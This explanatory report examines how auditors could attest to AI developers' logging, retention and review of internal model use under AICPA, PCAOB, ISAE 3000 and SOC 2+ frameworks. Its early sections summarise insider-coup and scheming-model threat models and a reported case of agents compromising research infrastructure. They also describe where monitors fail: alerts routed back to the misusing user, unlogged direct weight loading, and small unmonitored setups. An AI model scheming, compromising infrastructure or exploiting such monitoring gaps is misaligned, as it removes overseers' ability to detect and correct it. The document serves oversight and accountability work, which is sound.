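# Independent attestation of AI developers' internal model usage records

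## What would be verified, and why outsiders want it verified

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also use them heavily. Their staff run models to write code, monitor experiments, draft documents and test other models, often before public release and sometimes in versions that are never released. Outsiders have almost no way to find out who used which model for what.

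One possible remedy is an attestation engagement, in which an independent accountant examines something another party is responsible for and reports on it to people who cannot check it themselves. Accountants already do this for claims about data security and greenhouse gas emissions. It is an open question whether they could do it for AI developers' records of their own model use.

### What internal model use is

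Internal model use is any use of a developer's models by or for its own staff, executives or contractors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's safety practices, divides a model's life into research, when the company keeps it in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when the company watches its behavior closely; and external deployment. Internal model use begins in the research stage and continues after release, since staff keep using the model.

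Some of the models staff use have fewer safeguards than the public ones. A developer trains its public models to refuse certain requests and often adds filters that block others. Researchers need versions without these safeguards, for instance to measure how much a model could help someone trying to poison people if it did not refuse.

Much internal use also happens unattended. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and editing files, and agents can start other agents. An employee may start several in the evening and read the results the next morning. The person responsible for a command may therefore be several steps removed from it, which matters when someone later asks who did what.

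Staff use models through several access paths. They may use a chat tool, an agent system, or an internal API, which lets other programs call the model. They may also load the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) directly onto a computing cluster. A usage record is a stored entry showing who or what used which model, when, and through which access path, along with the input and output.

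The volume of internal AI use is large and growing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organization used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This increase is consistent with the estimate by Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

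The Rundown AI reported that agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Having a person watch each agent live would take nearly six people per researcher, each working an eight-hour day.

Employees outside research also use the models. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times more model output in June 2026 than in November 2025. According to an Anthropic index based partly on ratings by the company's own Claude models, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

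Developers can already count much of what their staff do with models, but not necessarily all of it. In the methodology notes to its September post, OpenAI said that its metrics of coding-agent use cover "most, but not all, usage", because the tools change so quickly. OpenAI may well log usage that these metrics leave out, but an auditor would still want to know what that usage was.

### Why record it

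The more dramatic reason is the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them can refuse or expose the plan. A leader with a large enough AI workforce needs far fewer of them. The paper lists the heads of AI companies among the most likely plotters. Such a person could demand exclusive use of the strongest models, or direct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing.

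This is a forecast about systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the paper was written. The paper's practical advice is more modest than its scenario, and several parts of that advice concern records.

They recommend that developers log activity and review it afterwards, in addition to training models to refuse and monitoring them live, because a single session may not reveal misuse. Some steps toward a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and finding a security hole to exploit it looks much like finding one to patch it. Misuse may only become apparent over many sessions, so they want reviewers to look at patterns of activity alongside "context about the users' role and duties".

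For models without guardrails, they list options rather than a rule. A developer could allow access only through APIs that log and monitor use, require several people to give permission, or avoid training such models in the first place. They admit that fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) remains a gap that needs more research, because technical staff do it all the time and any run could produce a model that departs from the developer's rules of behavior. Any measures must work against "even the most senior insiders", because senior executives may have, or may demand, the permissions to get around them.

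The Forethought paper also proposes that developers share who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. For high-stakes uses such as AI research, developers would give this information to trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version. Independent auditors would have deep enough access to verify that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate.

One objection is that a leader trying to seize power would switch off the logging. The paper concedes that a leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, and that security measures can slow work or create legal risk, but it argues that safeguards become harder to remove as they become better established. That argument is stronger where outsiders expect a report every year and would notice if one didn't arrive.

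In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler worries about risks from the models themselves. He points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze safety test results, so a model can help write the code that is supposed to contain it. Adler thinks an AI company is more like a laboratory handling pathogens, where an internal lapse can harm people outside, than a carmaker, which can drive a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering the public.

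Adler asks companies, at minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs for signs of scheming (a model covertly working against its developer) and follow up on what they find. A stronger version would add controls that can intervene while the model is running. Adler advises people to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company specifically says it can.

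When Adler wrote, this worry was mostly hypothetical. Then, on July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Both arguments lead to logging everything, but they require different records. Catching an insider requires a record that identifies the person behind a request, however many agents relayed it, and a reviewer who knows what that person's job is. Months of history matter more than any one exchange. To catch a misbehaving model, reviewers need everything the model read and every command it ran, with its written reasoning where there is any. Which employee started the session matters much less, and Adler wants monitoring even at companies that fully trust their employees.

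The reviewers differ too. Engineers with automated monitors are the right people to notice a model evading its restrictions, which they need to do within minutes, but they are badly placed to question the chief executive. That requires someone the executive cannot dismiss, perhaps someone who answers to a committee of the board.

One of OpenAI's safeguards shows how different the two purposes can be. In a 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the alarm was false and the work should continue. This is sensible when the model has strayed from what the user wanted, but it doesn't help when the user is misusing the model, because the alert goes to that same user. A monitor that looks for disobedient models will also find little wrong with one that does exactly what a powerful user tells it.

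Outsiders have reason to want both kinds of record checked independently. The people who run the company control the logs, and logs meant to reveal insider misuse should cover their conduct too. For misbehaving models, the difficulty is coverage. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. One example it gives is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments. Apollo says that examining a finished model shortly before release cannot answer such questions.

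### Logging, retention and review

The statement "We log and monitor internal use" contains at least three claims, and a developer could fulfill any one of them while failing the others.

- **Logging:** every use that should leave a usage record does leave one.
- **Retention:** the company keeps those records, unaltered, for as long as it says it does.
- **Review:** someone other than the user examines the records, by a stated method, and acts on what turns up.

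A developer can fail at logging, review or retention while doing the other two well. One developer might record every session and store the records safely for five years, but never review them. Another might review every log entry the day it arrives, but miss the use that most needs watching because researchers who load weights directly onto the cluster leave no entry. A third might record everything and check it within the hour, but delete it after 30 days. If a whistleblower came forward in the third month with a suspicion about a senior colleague, the records needed to investigate it would be gone.

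These failures leave different traces, so an auditor needs separate evidence for each claim. Sampling the log may show that reviewers did their work, but it cannot show that the log is complete, because a missing entry is never in the sample.

### The parts of an attestation engagement

A warehouse is a simpler case than an AI company. Suppose a firm stores vaccines for hospitals and tells them that it kept its cold room between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius all year, and that staff dealt with every temperature alarm within an hour. The hospitals cannot monitor the cold room themselves, but they can ask the firm to hire an independent accountant to check these claims.

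The warehouse firm is the **responsible party** because it answers for the cold room. The hospitals are the **intended users** of the accountant's work. The **subject matter** is the room's temperature and the handling of alarms over the year. The **criteria** for judging it are the permitted temperature range, the required frequency of sensor readings, and the one-hour limit. The firm's written claim is its **assertion**.

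The accountant, or **auditor** (called a "practitioner" in US attestation standards), then gathers **evidence**. The auditor might check the sensor against a calibrated thermometer, look for gaps in the readings, pick 40 alarms and trace what staff did about each, and visit at night. Finally, the auditor writes a **report** telling the hospitals what was examined, against which criteria, and with what result. The type of engagement determines how much work the auditor does and how firm the report's conclusion is.

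The report would not show that the vaccines work, and it would not help the hospitals much if the criteria were bad. For example, a firm that set its permitted range at 2 to 20 degrees could ruin the vaccines and still get a clean report.

The roles carry over easily to an AI company. The developer is the responsible party, and the intended users might be its board, a regulator, large customers or the public. The subject matter is the developer's logging, retention and review of internal model use. A report on these would not show that the models are safe, just as the warehouse report does not show that the vaccines are. The criteria and the evidence are harder. Someone has to write the criteria, and evidence is more difficult to gather than in a cold room, which is a single space with one temperature, because a developer has many access paths and its staff build new ones as part of their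 job.

### What developers have published

OpenAI has described its own monitoring several times in 2026. In March it reported on a system that had been checking its internal coding agents for five months. According to the trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of sessions, and no real session had triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 sessions, many of them tests by staff, had triggered a moderate alert and gone to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

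The figure is high and unusually specific, but it comes from the company itself and covers only coding traffic. The missing 0.1% deserves more attention than its size suggests, because it includes bespoke or local setups, where a skilled insider who preferred not to leave a record would probably work.

By October the system had grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes five layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The company also audits its current internal traffic and tests its monitors by attacking them. Its stated aim is to detect misaligned models and unauthorized behavior by agents. That is much closer to Adler's concern than to Forethought's.

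No frontier developer appears to have announced an attestation engagement on its usage records as of early December 2026. The closest equivalent is embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside the company. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge in September. On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their brief includes the company's monitoring systems.

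The pilot disappointed some of the people who had wanted it. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR reported that it looked much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

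Embedded evaluation is somewhat similar to attestation in method, but it covers different subject matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards subversion by models, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The list does not include what OpenAI's staff and executives ask the models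 to do.

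## The attestation standards and the kinds of engagement they allow

In the United States, an auditor reporting on usage records would normally follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). These standards cover almost any subject. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, keeps an older version, *AT Section 101*, whose examples of subjects include the square footage of a building, a company's internal controls and its human resource practices.

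An AI developer's logs fit easily within the attestation standards. Choosing the kind of engagement takes more thought, because an engagement on the same logs could produce an opinion, a weaker conclusion or only a list of findings.

### How the sections fit together

The AICPA's sections carry the prefix AT-C, and an auditor applies at least two of them in an engagement. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes them as building blocks. AT-C 105 sets out the common concepts and applies to every engagement. The auditor adds one section from the 200 series, which determines the level of service, and, for certain subjects, a section from the 300 series. DCAA (2025), the agency that audits US defense contractors, cites AT-C 105, 205 and 315 together in its manual's guidance on reporting examinations.

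AT-C 105 produces no report of its own. The others differ in who does the measuring and what the reader gets.

| Section | Who measures or evaluates | Assurance | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-C 205, assertion-based examination | The developer, which then makes an assertion | Reasonable | An opinion on the subject matter or on the assertion |
| AT-C 206, direct examination | The auditor | Reasonable | An opinion on the subject matter |
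| AT-C 210, review | The developer | Limited | A conclusion on whether the auditor knows of any material changes needed, with a summary of the work |
| AT-C 215, agreed-upon procedures | Nobody has to; the auditor carries out a list of procedures | None | The procedures and what the auditor found |
| AT-C 315, compliance (examined together with AT-C 205) | The developer | Reasonable | An opinion on compliance with specified requirements |

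In an AT-C 205 examination, the more demanding kind of engagement, the developer evaluates its own logging, retention and review against the criteria and reports the result in writing. The auditor then tests whether that result is correct. The examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

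The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) added direct examinations, in which the auditor does the measuring and the developer need not assert anything. EY's *AICPA issues new guidance* (2020) predicted that the change would help small and early-stage companies, some of which lack the staff or systems to measure for themselves. A frontier AI developer can hardly claim to lack either. Direct examination may still appeal to suspicious outsiders because the company doesn't measure its own usage first, but it also means that management doesn't commit itself to a claim in writing.

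AT-C 315 applies to compliance with outside requirements such as laws, regulations and contracts. Its PCAOB counterpart, *AT Section 601*, allows an examination only if the responsible party accepts responsibility for compliance and evaluates it, and enough evidence exists or could be developed. A logging policy that a developer wrote for itself probably falls outside AT-C 315, so an auditor would examine compliance with it under AT-C 205 alone. That would change if a statute or a customer's contract obliged the developer to follow the policy.

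No 300-series section covers internal controls in general. AT-C 320 covers only controls at a service provider that affect its customers' financial reporting. Glynn (2023), in *Update on Standards for Attestation Engagements*, mentioned that an AICPA task force was working on a standard or guide for generic internal control engagements, but the new sections the AICPA proposed in 2026 deal with sustainability. An auditor examining controls over usage records therefore relies mainly on the general rules.

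### Why a review probably won't do

An auditor probably cannot offer a review of controls over usage records, although a review costs less than an examination and still ends in a conclusion. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard, allowed an auditor to examine internal control or perform agreed-upon procedures on it, but not to review it. Older PCAOB wording also barred reviews of compliance with specified requirements. The PCAOB took its attestation standards from the AICPA's, and the AICPA's AT-C 210 appears to keep both bans, but an auditor should confirm this in the current wording before offering a developer a review.

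The ban makes sense because a reviewer mostly asks questions and compares figures with expected values. Glynn's example is a hotel, whose revenue an accountant can estimate from its occupancy and average room rate. An accountant can't use a similar estimate to tell whether anyone looked at the chief executive's sessions in March. That requires testing the control, and an auditor who tests it thoroughly is performing an examination.

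A review of the records themselves might still be possible. Suppose a developer stated that its staff ran 40 million model sessions last year and that it holds a record of each. An auditor could compare that total with staff numbers, computing capacity and the previous year's figure, and ask about anything odd. But the sessions that somebody kept out of the log may be far too few to change the total noticeably.

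### Three things an auditor could examine

The subject matter could be the controls over usage records, the records themselves, or the developer's compliance with a stated policy. A developer could pass on one of these and fail on another.

Suppose a developer publishes a policy with two promises. It will record every use of its unreleased models and keep each record for a year, and nobody will run a model without safeguards unless two managers have approved it. Here are three things that might happen during the year, each taken separately.

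| What happened | Controls | Records | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storage failure destroys six hours of records. Staff notice at once and follow the recovery procedure, but the entries are gone. | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Forty engineers can edit stored records without leaving a trace. None of them does. | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A researcher runs a model without safeguards after only one manager approves. The log captures the session and a reviewer reports it. | Pass | Pass | Fail |

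The first result depends on the criteria. If they required a second copy of every record in another location, the lost six hours would probably count against the controls too. In the third case, the breach is found because the records are good, so a developer with worse logs might have looked more compliant.

The second case is also harder than it appears in the table. If forty people could have altered the entries without leaving a trace, the auditor would have to compare the entries with an independent copy to know that none did. Without a copy, the auditor might be unable to give any opinion on the records.

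A company can also comply with its policy and still have incomplete records. If the first promise covered only the chat tool and the internal API, researchers could load weights directly onto the cluster without leaving an entry, and the company would still have kept that promise.

The controls are the best main subject for a recurring engagement. There are far too many records to check one by one, so an auditor examining them would end up relying on the controls anyway. Controls are also a better guide to the future. An auditor could recalculate OpenAI's coverage figure for its coding traffic, but a figure for a past period doesn't show what would happen when a team built a new tool. However, a reader may take an opinion on the controls to mean that the logs are complete, so the criteria should require the developer to compare its log with some independent trace of model use. The auditor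 should then repeat part of that comparison.

### An examination from start to finish

Under the PCAOB's text, an auditor can accept the work only if they are independent and know enough about the subject, though specialists can supply some of that knowledge. Someone must be clearly responsible for the subject matter, and the auditor needs reason to believe that suitable criteria exist and that readers will be able to see them. Criteria are suitable, roughly, if competent people applying them would reach similar results. If the developer could not find out which cluster jobs had loaded a model's weights, a careful auditor would decline the engagement or leave that access path out and make the omission obvious.

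The developer then prepares its **assertion**, which might state that from January 1 to December 31 the company's controls captured, retained and submitted for review the usage records from every access path, in accordance with named criteria. The auditor can help gather information, but the PCAOB text does not let the company base its assertion solely on the auditor's procedures. Before signing, management has to find out whether the controls covered every access path, and for some developers that may be the most useful result of the first year.

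The auditor next does a **risk assessment** to work out where the assertion could be materially wrong. Under the AICPA's 2026 proposals, an auditor examining controls would start from the purpose of each control. For other subjects, the Journal of Accountancy lists characteristics such as existence, completeness, accuracy and classification. For usage records, the auditor would ask whether each logged session took place, whether any sessions are missing, and whether each entry names the person who started the agent and the right version of the model.

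The auditor also has to decide how big an error must be to matter. Financial auditors can often start from a percentage, but a percentage is a poor guide here because even a small gap, such as the 0.1% of coding traffic outside OpenAI's monitoring, could be exploited. The auditor would have to consider who could exploit a gap as well as how large it is.

The auditor gathers evidence through tests chosen to address those risks. *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a Wiley guide for practitioners, covers tests of controls, analytical procedures, sampling, and work by the auditor's own specialists and the company's internal auditors. A specialist might trace an agent's commands back to the employee who launched it, but the auditor must understand enough to set that task and judge the result.

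Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich note in *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services* that the auditor should report known or suspected fraud and lawbreaking, uncorrected misstatements, and relevant control deficiencies to the responsible party. If the suspect runs the company, that report could go to the suspect. A developer that wanted the engagement to cover its own executives would name a committee of independent directors in the contract as the recipient of such reports.

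Toward the end of the engagement, management signs **written representations**, which are separate from the assertion, the claim the auditor tests. In them, management accepts responsibility for the subject matter and the criteria and confirms other information it has given. For usage records, management could usefully confirm that it has told the auditor about every access path it knows of. This would not prove that the list is complete, but if management had deliberately left out a path, it would have lied to the auditor in writing.

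The auditor then forms an **opinion** on whether the subject matter meets the criteria in all material respects. AT-C 205 generally permits an opinion on either the subject matter or the assertion, but Hepp and colleagues explain that a qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject matter, even when the assertion acknowledges the problem. For example, if a developer's assertion admitted that it had logged nothing on one of its clusters, the assertion would be true, and an opinion on the assertion alone could sound favorable. Readers of an opinion on the subject matter would learn that the logging fell short.

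### If the developer refuses to make an assertion

According to Hepp and colleagues, an auditor must withdraw from an AT-C 205 examination if the developer that hired the auditor refuses to provide a written assertion. An auditor who withdraws issues no opinion, so outsiders might never know the engagement had begun unless the developer had announced it or promised a report by a certain date.

Someone other than the developer, perhaps a large customer or an investor, could hire the auditor. The PCAOB's text then allows a report on the subject matter without an assertion from the developer, but the auditor should restrict the report's use. This option is of limited help because the developer controls the clusters and the logs, and if it won't sign a statement about them, it may not let an outside auditor search them.

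The developer might instead propose a direct examination under AT-C 206, which does not require an assertion. Hepp and colleagues point out that the auditor must still ask why the company hasn't evaluated the subject matter or, if it has, why it won't make an assertion about it. A company that has just built its logging system may have a good reason, but the auditor should be concerned if a company has already tested its logs and prefers not to make an assertion about the results. Direct examination is unavailable where AT-C 315 or another 300-series section applies, so a developer could not use it to avoid making an assertion about compliance with a logging law.

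### The international standard and the changes under way

Outside the United States, the usual standard is International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised), which covers assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. The Journal of Accountancy reported when the AICPA issued AT-C 105, 205 and 210 that they were based on ISAE 3000, so an auditor who knows one system will recognize most of the other.

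Unlike the American standards, ISAE 3000 covers reasonable and limited assurance in one document, and it leaves agreed-upon procedures to another standard. It also has no counterpart to the American ban on reviewing internal control, so a developer outside the US could in principle obtain limited assurance on its controls over usage records. A reader comparing two developers' reports would need to check which level of assurance each one gave.

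The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published a draft on February 26, 2026 that would rewrite AT-C 105, 205 and 210, and a second in March that would make matching amendments to AT-C 206, 215, 315 and others. The main focus is sustainability reporting, and the changes would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, with earlier use permitted, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

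Some of the general changes would still affect usage records. The drafts would require more work on fraud risk in examinations and increase the difference between an examination and a review. An examiner would need evidence that the information used in the work is accurate and complete. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the draft review section does not include that requirement. A review would therefore be a poor way to save money when the main concern is whether a log is complete.

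Comments on the AICPA's proposed SSAEs closed on June 30. *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (AICPA, 2026) lists 23 responses from accounting firms, professional societies and government auditors, and none from an AI company. In February the AICPA expected to adopt the changes in 2027, after further deliberation, so an engagement in the next year or two would most likely follow the existing sections.

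The PCAOB has its own, older attestation standards, which it calls interim standards. When it asked for comment on them in 2022, the Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents audit firms, replied that its members were seeing more requests for attestation reports under the AICPA's standards. The interim standards remain in use, but the PCAOB is removing three paragraphs on quality control from their general attestation section on December 15, 2026.

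A developer whose shares trade publicly could probably still have a voluntary examination of its usage records done under AT-C 205, because AICPA (2026) describes its attestation standards as also applying where PCAOB standards are not mandatory.

### Where to start, and what to aim for

Agreed-upon procedures are the best choice for a first attempt. The auditor carries out specified steps and reports the results without an overall verdict. Accountants do this for routine matters such as travel and credit card transactions, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and the format suits a subject that nobody has audited before. The developer doesn't have to make an assertion it can't yet support. Glynn adds that the parties can develop the procedures as the work goes on, which would help if the auditor discovers partway through that a research team runs models in its own way.

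In one procedure, the auditor might take 200 cluster jobs that loaded an unreleased model's weights and look for a usage record of each. In another, the auditor might ask the developer to produce five executives' sessions from ten months earlier. An informed reader would learn more from a report that the auditor found records for 183 of the 200 jobs than from many favorable opinions, and the developer would have 17 cases to investigate. Under current rules the auditor can usually issue such a report for general use, whereas the older approach in PCAOB's *AT Section 201* restricted it to the parties who had agreed on the procedures.

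However, whoever chooses the procedures can shape the result. A developer could have the auditor check 200 sessions from its chat tool, where logging is easy, and publish a perfect score. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit their purpose, but the intended readers no longer have to agree that they are sufficient. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements* warns that these engagements involve too little work to support the fuller findings and recommendations of other audits. A board committee or the outside researchers already assessing OpenAI could help choose the procedures, and the developer could commit in advance to publishing all the results.

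A developer could start even more cautiously by hiring consultants to find the gaps privately. That may be sensible preparation, but the PCAOB warns against turning work meant only to improve a client's controls into a report that gives assurance about them.

The longer-term aim should be an annual AT-C 205 examination of the controls, covering a full year. The auditor would then decide how much testing was enough, and management would have to take responsibility for a claim about the whole system rather than selected parts. This requires settled criteria and a reliable list of access paths, so a developer isn't ready if researchers are still opening routes to the models that nobody adds to the list. It would be reasonable to switch to an examination after two consecutive years of agreed-upon procedures that found no unlisted access path.

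## Adding internal model use to a SOC 2 examination

An AI developer that sells to businesses probably already pays an auditor to examine some of its controls every year. Corporate customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a supplier with their data, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one for their commercial products. A developer could ask the same auditor to examine its records of internal model use too, which would probably cost less than a separate engagement.

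### What a SOC 2 examination covers

A SOC 2 examination covers a service organization, which is a company, or part of one, that provides services to others. Management describes the system it uses to provide those services and asserts that the description is accurate and the controls work.

The auditor judges the description against the description criteria and the controls against the trust services criteria, both of which the AICPA sets out in *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*. The trust services criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The controls must provide reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". Service commitments are mostly promises to customers, such as keeping their data confidential or keeping the service running.

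In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often a year, and also includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, with a list of the auditor's tests and their results. A Type 1 report on usage records might show that a developer had a well-designed logging system on August 1, but it would not show whether the system was still running in September.

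The scope of a SOC 2 report can be narrow. METR is one of the groups now assessing OpenAI, and its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only its "Production Inspect Action Platform" on a single day, August 1, 2025. A SOC 2 report is supposed to cover a particular system, but a headline such as "METR has a SOC 2 report" would suggest something broader.

### Why the report can miss a training cluster

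The security criteria come in nine groups, numbered CC1 to CC9. CC6 and CC7 come closest to covering internal model use. CC6 addresses whether the company approves accounts, limits people's access to what their jobs require and removes it when they leave. CC7 addresses whether the company monitors for signs of attack or failure, works out which events matter and responds to them.

An auditor testing CC6 might take 25 employees who left during the year and check when each one lost access. For CC7, the auditor might pick several security alerts and trace what staff did about them. An auditor of usage records would want to see the results of these tests, but a company could satisfy both groups of criteria without storing any prompts.

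Suppose a researcher loads an unreleased model onto a training cluster and asks it to find weaknesses in a government's computer network. The developer could still receive a clean SOC 2 report for that year, and the auditor would have done nothing wrong. The auditor tests controls over the system that management describes, which is probably the one that serves customers. If the cluster isn't part of that system, the auditor has no reason to examine it.

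Adding the cluster to the description wouldn't solve the problem. The researcher had permission to use both the cluster and the model, so the access controls worked. Researchers load weights there all day, so monitoring for unusual activity may not flag anything. The developer has probably made no promise to customers about what its researchers ask unreleased models, so it hasn't broken a service commitment.

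A SOC 2 examination can also leave a gap when the developer rents hardware, because management can choose the "carve-out method", which leaves a supplier's controls out of the description. If a cloud company runs the cluster and holds some of the logs, the auditor may not test the controls that protect those logs.

### How SOC 2+ works

A developer can ask for additions to the standard examination. AICPA's *SOC 2® + Additional Subject Matter* distinguishes two kinds, which a developer can combine.

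**Additional criteria** are further benchmarks for the controls. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide gives the security requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as an example. Another example is the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit.

**Additional subject matter** is something else the auditor examines, using criteria suited to it. The guide's examples include the physical characteristics of a company's facilities, such as square footage, and historical data on the availability of its computing resources. The second example is encouraging for usage records because the auditor judges whether the historical data are complete and accurate, which are two of the main things an outsider would want to know about a log.

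Adding internal model use to a SOC 2 examination normally requires additional subject matter, because additional criteria alone do not change the system's boundary. If a developer describes only its customer platform, the auditor will examine only that platform, however many criteria the developer adds.

The Cloud Security Alliance now also has an AI Controls Matrix, which shows both the appeal and the limits of additional criteria. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to check that a provider has version-controlled policies specifically for model assurance, and to look for policies on matters such as audit logging in cloud machine-learning pipelines. These checks come closer to covering a training cluster than the trust services criteria do. But a developer could have an excellent policy on pipeline logging while its researchers ran models on a cluster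 outside the pipeline.

AICPA & CIMA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019) explains that when an examination includes additional subject matter, the auditor also reports on whether it "is presented in accordance with the additional suitable criteria". In principle, a developer could get a clean opinion on its customer platform and a separate, qualified opinion on its usage records in the same document. A customer who checked only that the developer had a SOC 2 report would miss the qualified opinion.

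### Is internal use related to the services?

The main obstacle is that the AICPA's description of SOC 2+ refers to additional subject matter "related to the service organization's services". The phrase comes from a short summary of guidance, and the 2019 explanation of additional subject matter does not repeat it, so treating it as a precise rule would be a mistake. Still, an auditor would want a reason to include staff use of unreleased models in a report on a commercial product.

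There is a good case for including much internal model use in a SOC 2 examination, because it can affect customers. Staff and customers often use the same models on the same infrastructure, and customers have an interest in who ran a model without safeguards on servers that also hold their prompts. Some internal use involves customer data directly, such as running a model over customers' conversations to look for misuse. Agents also write much of the code that runs the service. An unreleased model may later become a product, and if an insider had trained a hidden loyalty into it, as Forethought fears, customers would be buying a compromised model.

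The argument is much weaker when the internal use doesn't affect customers. An executive might ask a research model that the company will never release how to pressure a group of legislators. Customers' data would remain secure and the service would keep running. The legislators and the public would have an interest in that session, but a SOC 2 report is for people who know the system and deal with it. If the auditor could include the session because the executive's conduct affects the company and therefore its services, the same reasoning would allow the auditor to include activities that have little to do with those services.

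The case for including coding agents, shared servers and future products seems strong enough for an auditor to accept. The executive's session is probably out of scope, which is unfortunate because it is closer to the kind of misuse that Forethought worries about. A SOC 2+ examination that followed the AICPA's phrase strictly could cover most internal use by volume but omit some of the most important uses.

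A developer might be able to fix this by promising customers in its contracts that it will log, retain and review all internal use of its models. That promise would be one of the terms on which it provides the service, so the auditor would have a much better reason to include the executive's session. Some auditors might still object that the promise concerns something other than the system, so the developer should settle this with its auditor before announcing anything.

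### Two alternatives

The AICPA also has a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which covers an organization's cybersecurity risk management program. Any organization can have one, and it normally covers the whole entity. Management can't carve out suppliers, because it remains responsible for every control in the program, including those that third parties perform. A rented training cluster would therefore be much harder to leave out than in a SOC 2 examination.

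The other option is a separate examination under AT-C 205, with internal model use as its only subject. This wouldn't be a strange request, because the AICPA says clients increasingly ask practitioners for work on subjects such as governance and related controls. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* also advertises "AI Risk Report" services under the AICPA's standards.

| | SOC 2+ | SOC for Cybersecurity | Separate AT-C 205 examination |
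|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | A system that provides services, plus the additional subject matter | The whole organization's cybersecurity program, unless management narrows it | Whatever the developer and auditor agree on |
| **Criteria for the controls** | Trust services criteria, plus criteria for internal use | Usually the trust services criteria for security, availability and confidentiality | Criteria for internal use |
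| **Readers** | Parties who understand the system | Anyone | Anyone, if the criteria are available to them |
| **Tests and results in the report** | Yes, in a Type 2 report | Not among the standard contents | Optional |

SOC for Cybersecurity has the better scope and the wider readership, but it is designed for cybersecurity controls, which mainly protect information and systems from people who shouldn't have access to them. A chief executive who has full permission to use a model and uses it for a bad purpose hasn't necessarily breached security.

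### What the scope could look like

The differences are easier to see in the scope paragraph of a report. The following examples use a fictional developer, Larkfield AI, which sells access to its models through the Larkfield API and trains new ones on a separate cluster.

**SOC 2+ (Type 2)**

> We examined Larkfield's description of the Larkfield API, and the design and operating effectiveness of its controls, from January 1 to December 31, 2027, against the trust services criteria for security and confidentiality. We also examined, against the criteria in Appendix A, Larkfield's statement that it logged, retained and reviewed internal use of every model that it offered, or was preparing to offer, through the API during the year. We did not examine internal use of other models.

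The researcher's Saturday session is in scope if Larkfield was preparing to release the model. Management decides that, and someone who wanted privacy could choose a model with no release date. The last sentence is therefore essential, because many readers would otherwise assume that the auditor had examined everything.

**SOC for Cybersecurity**

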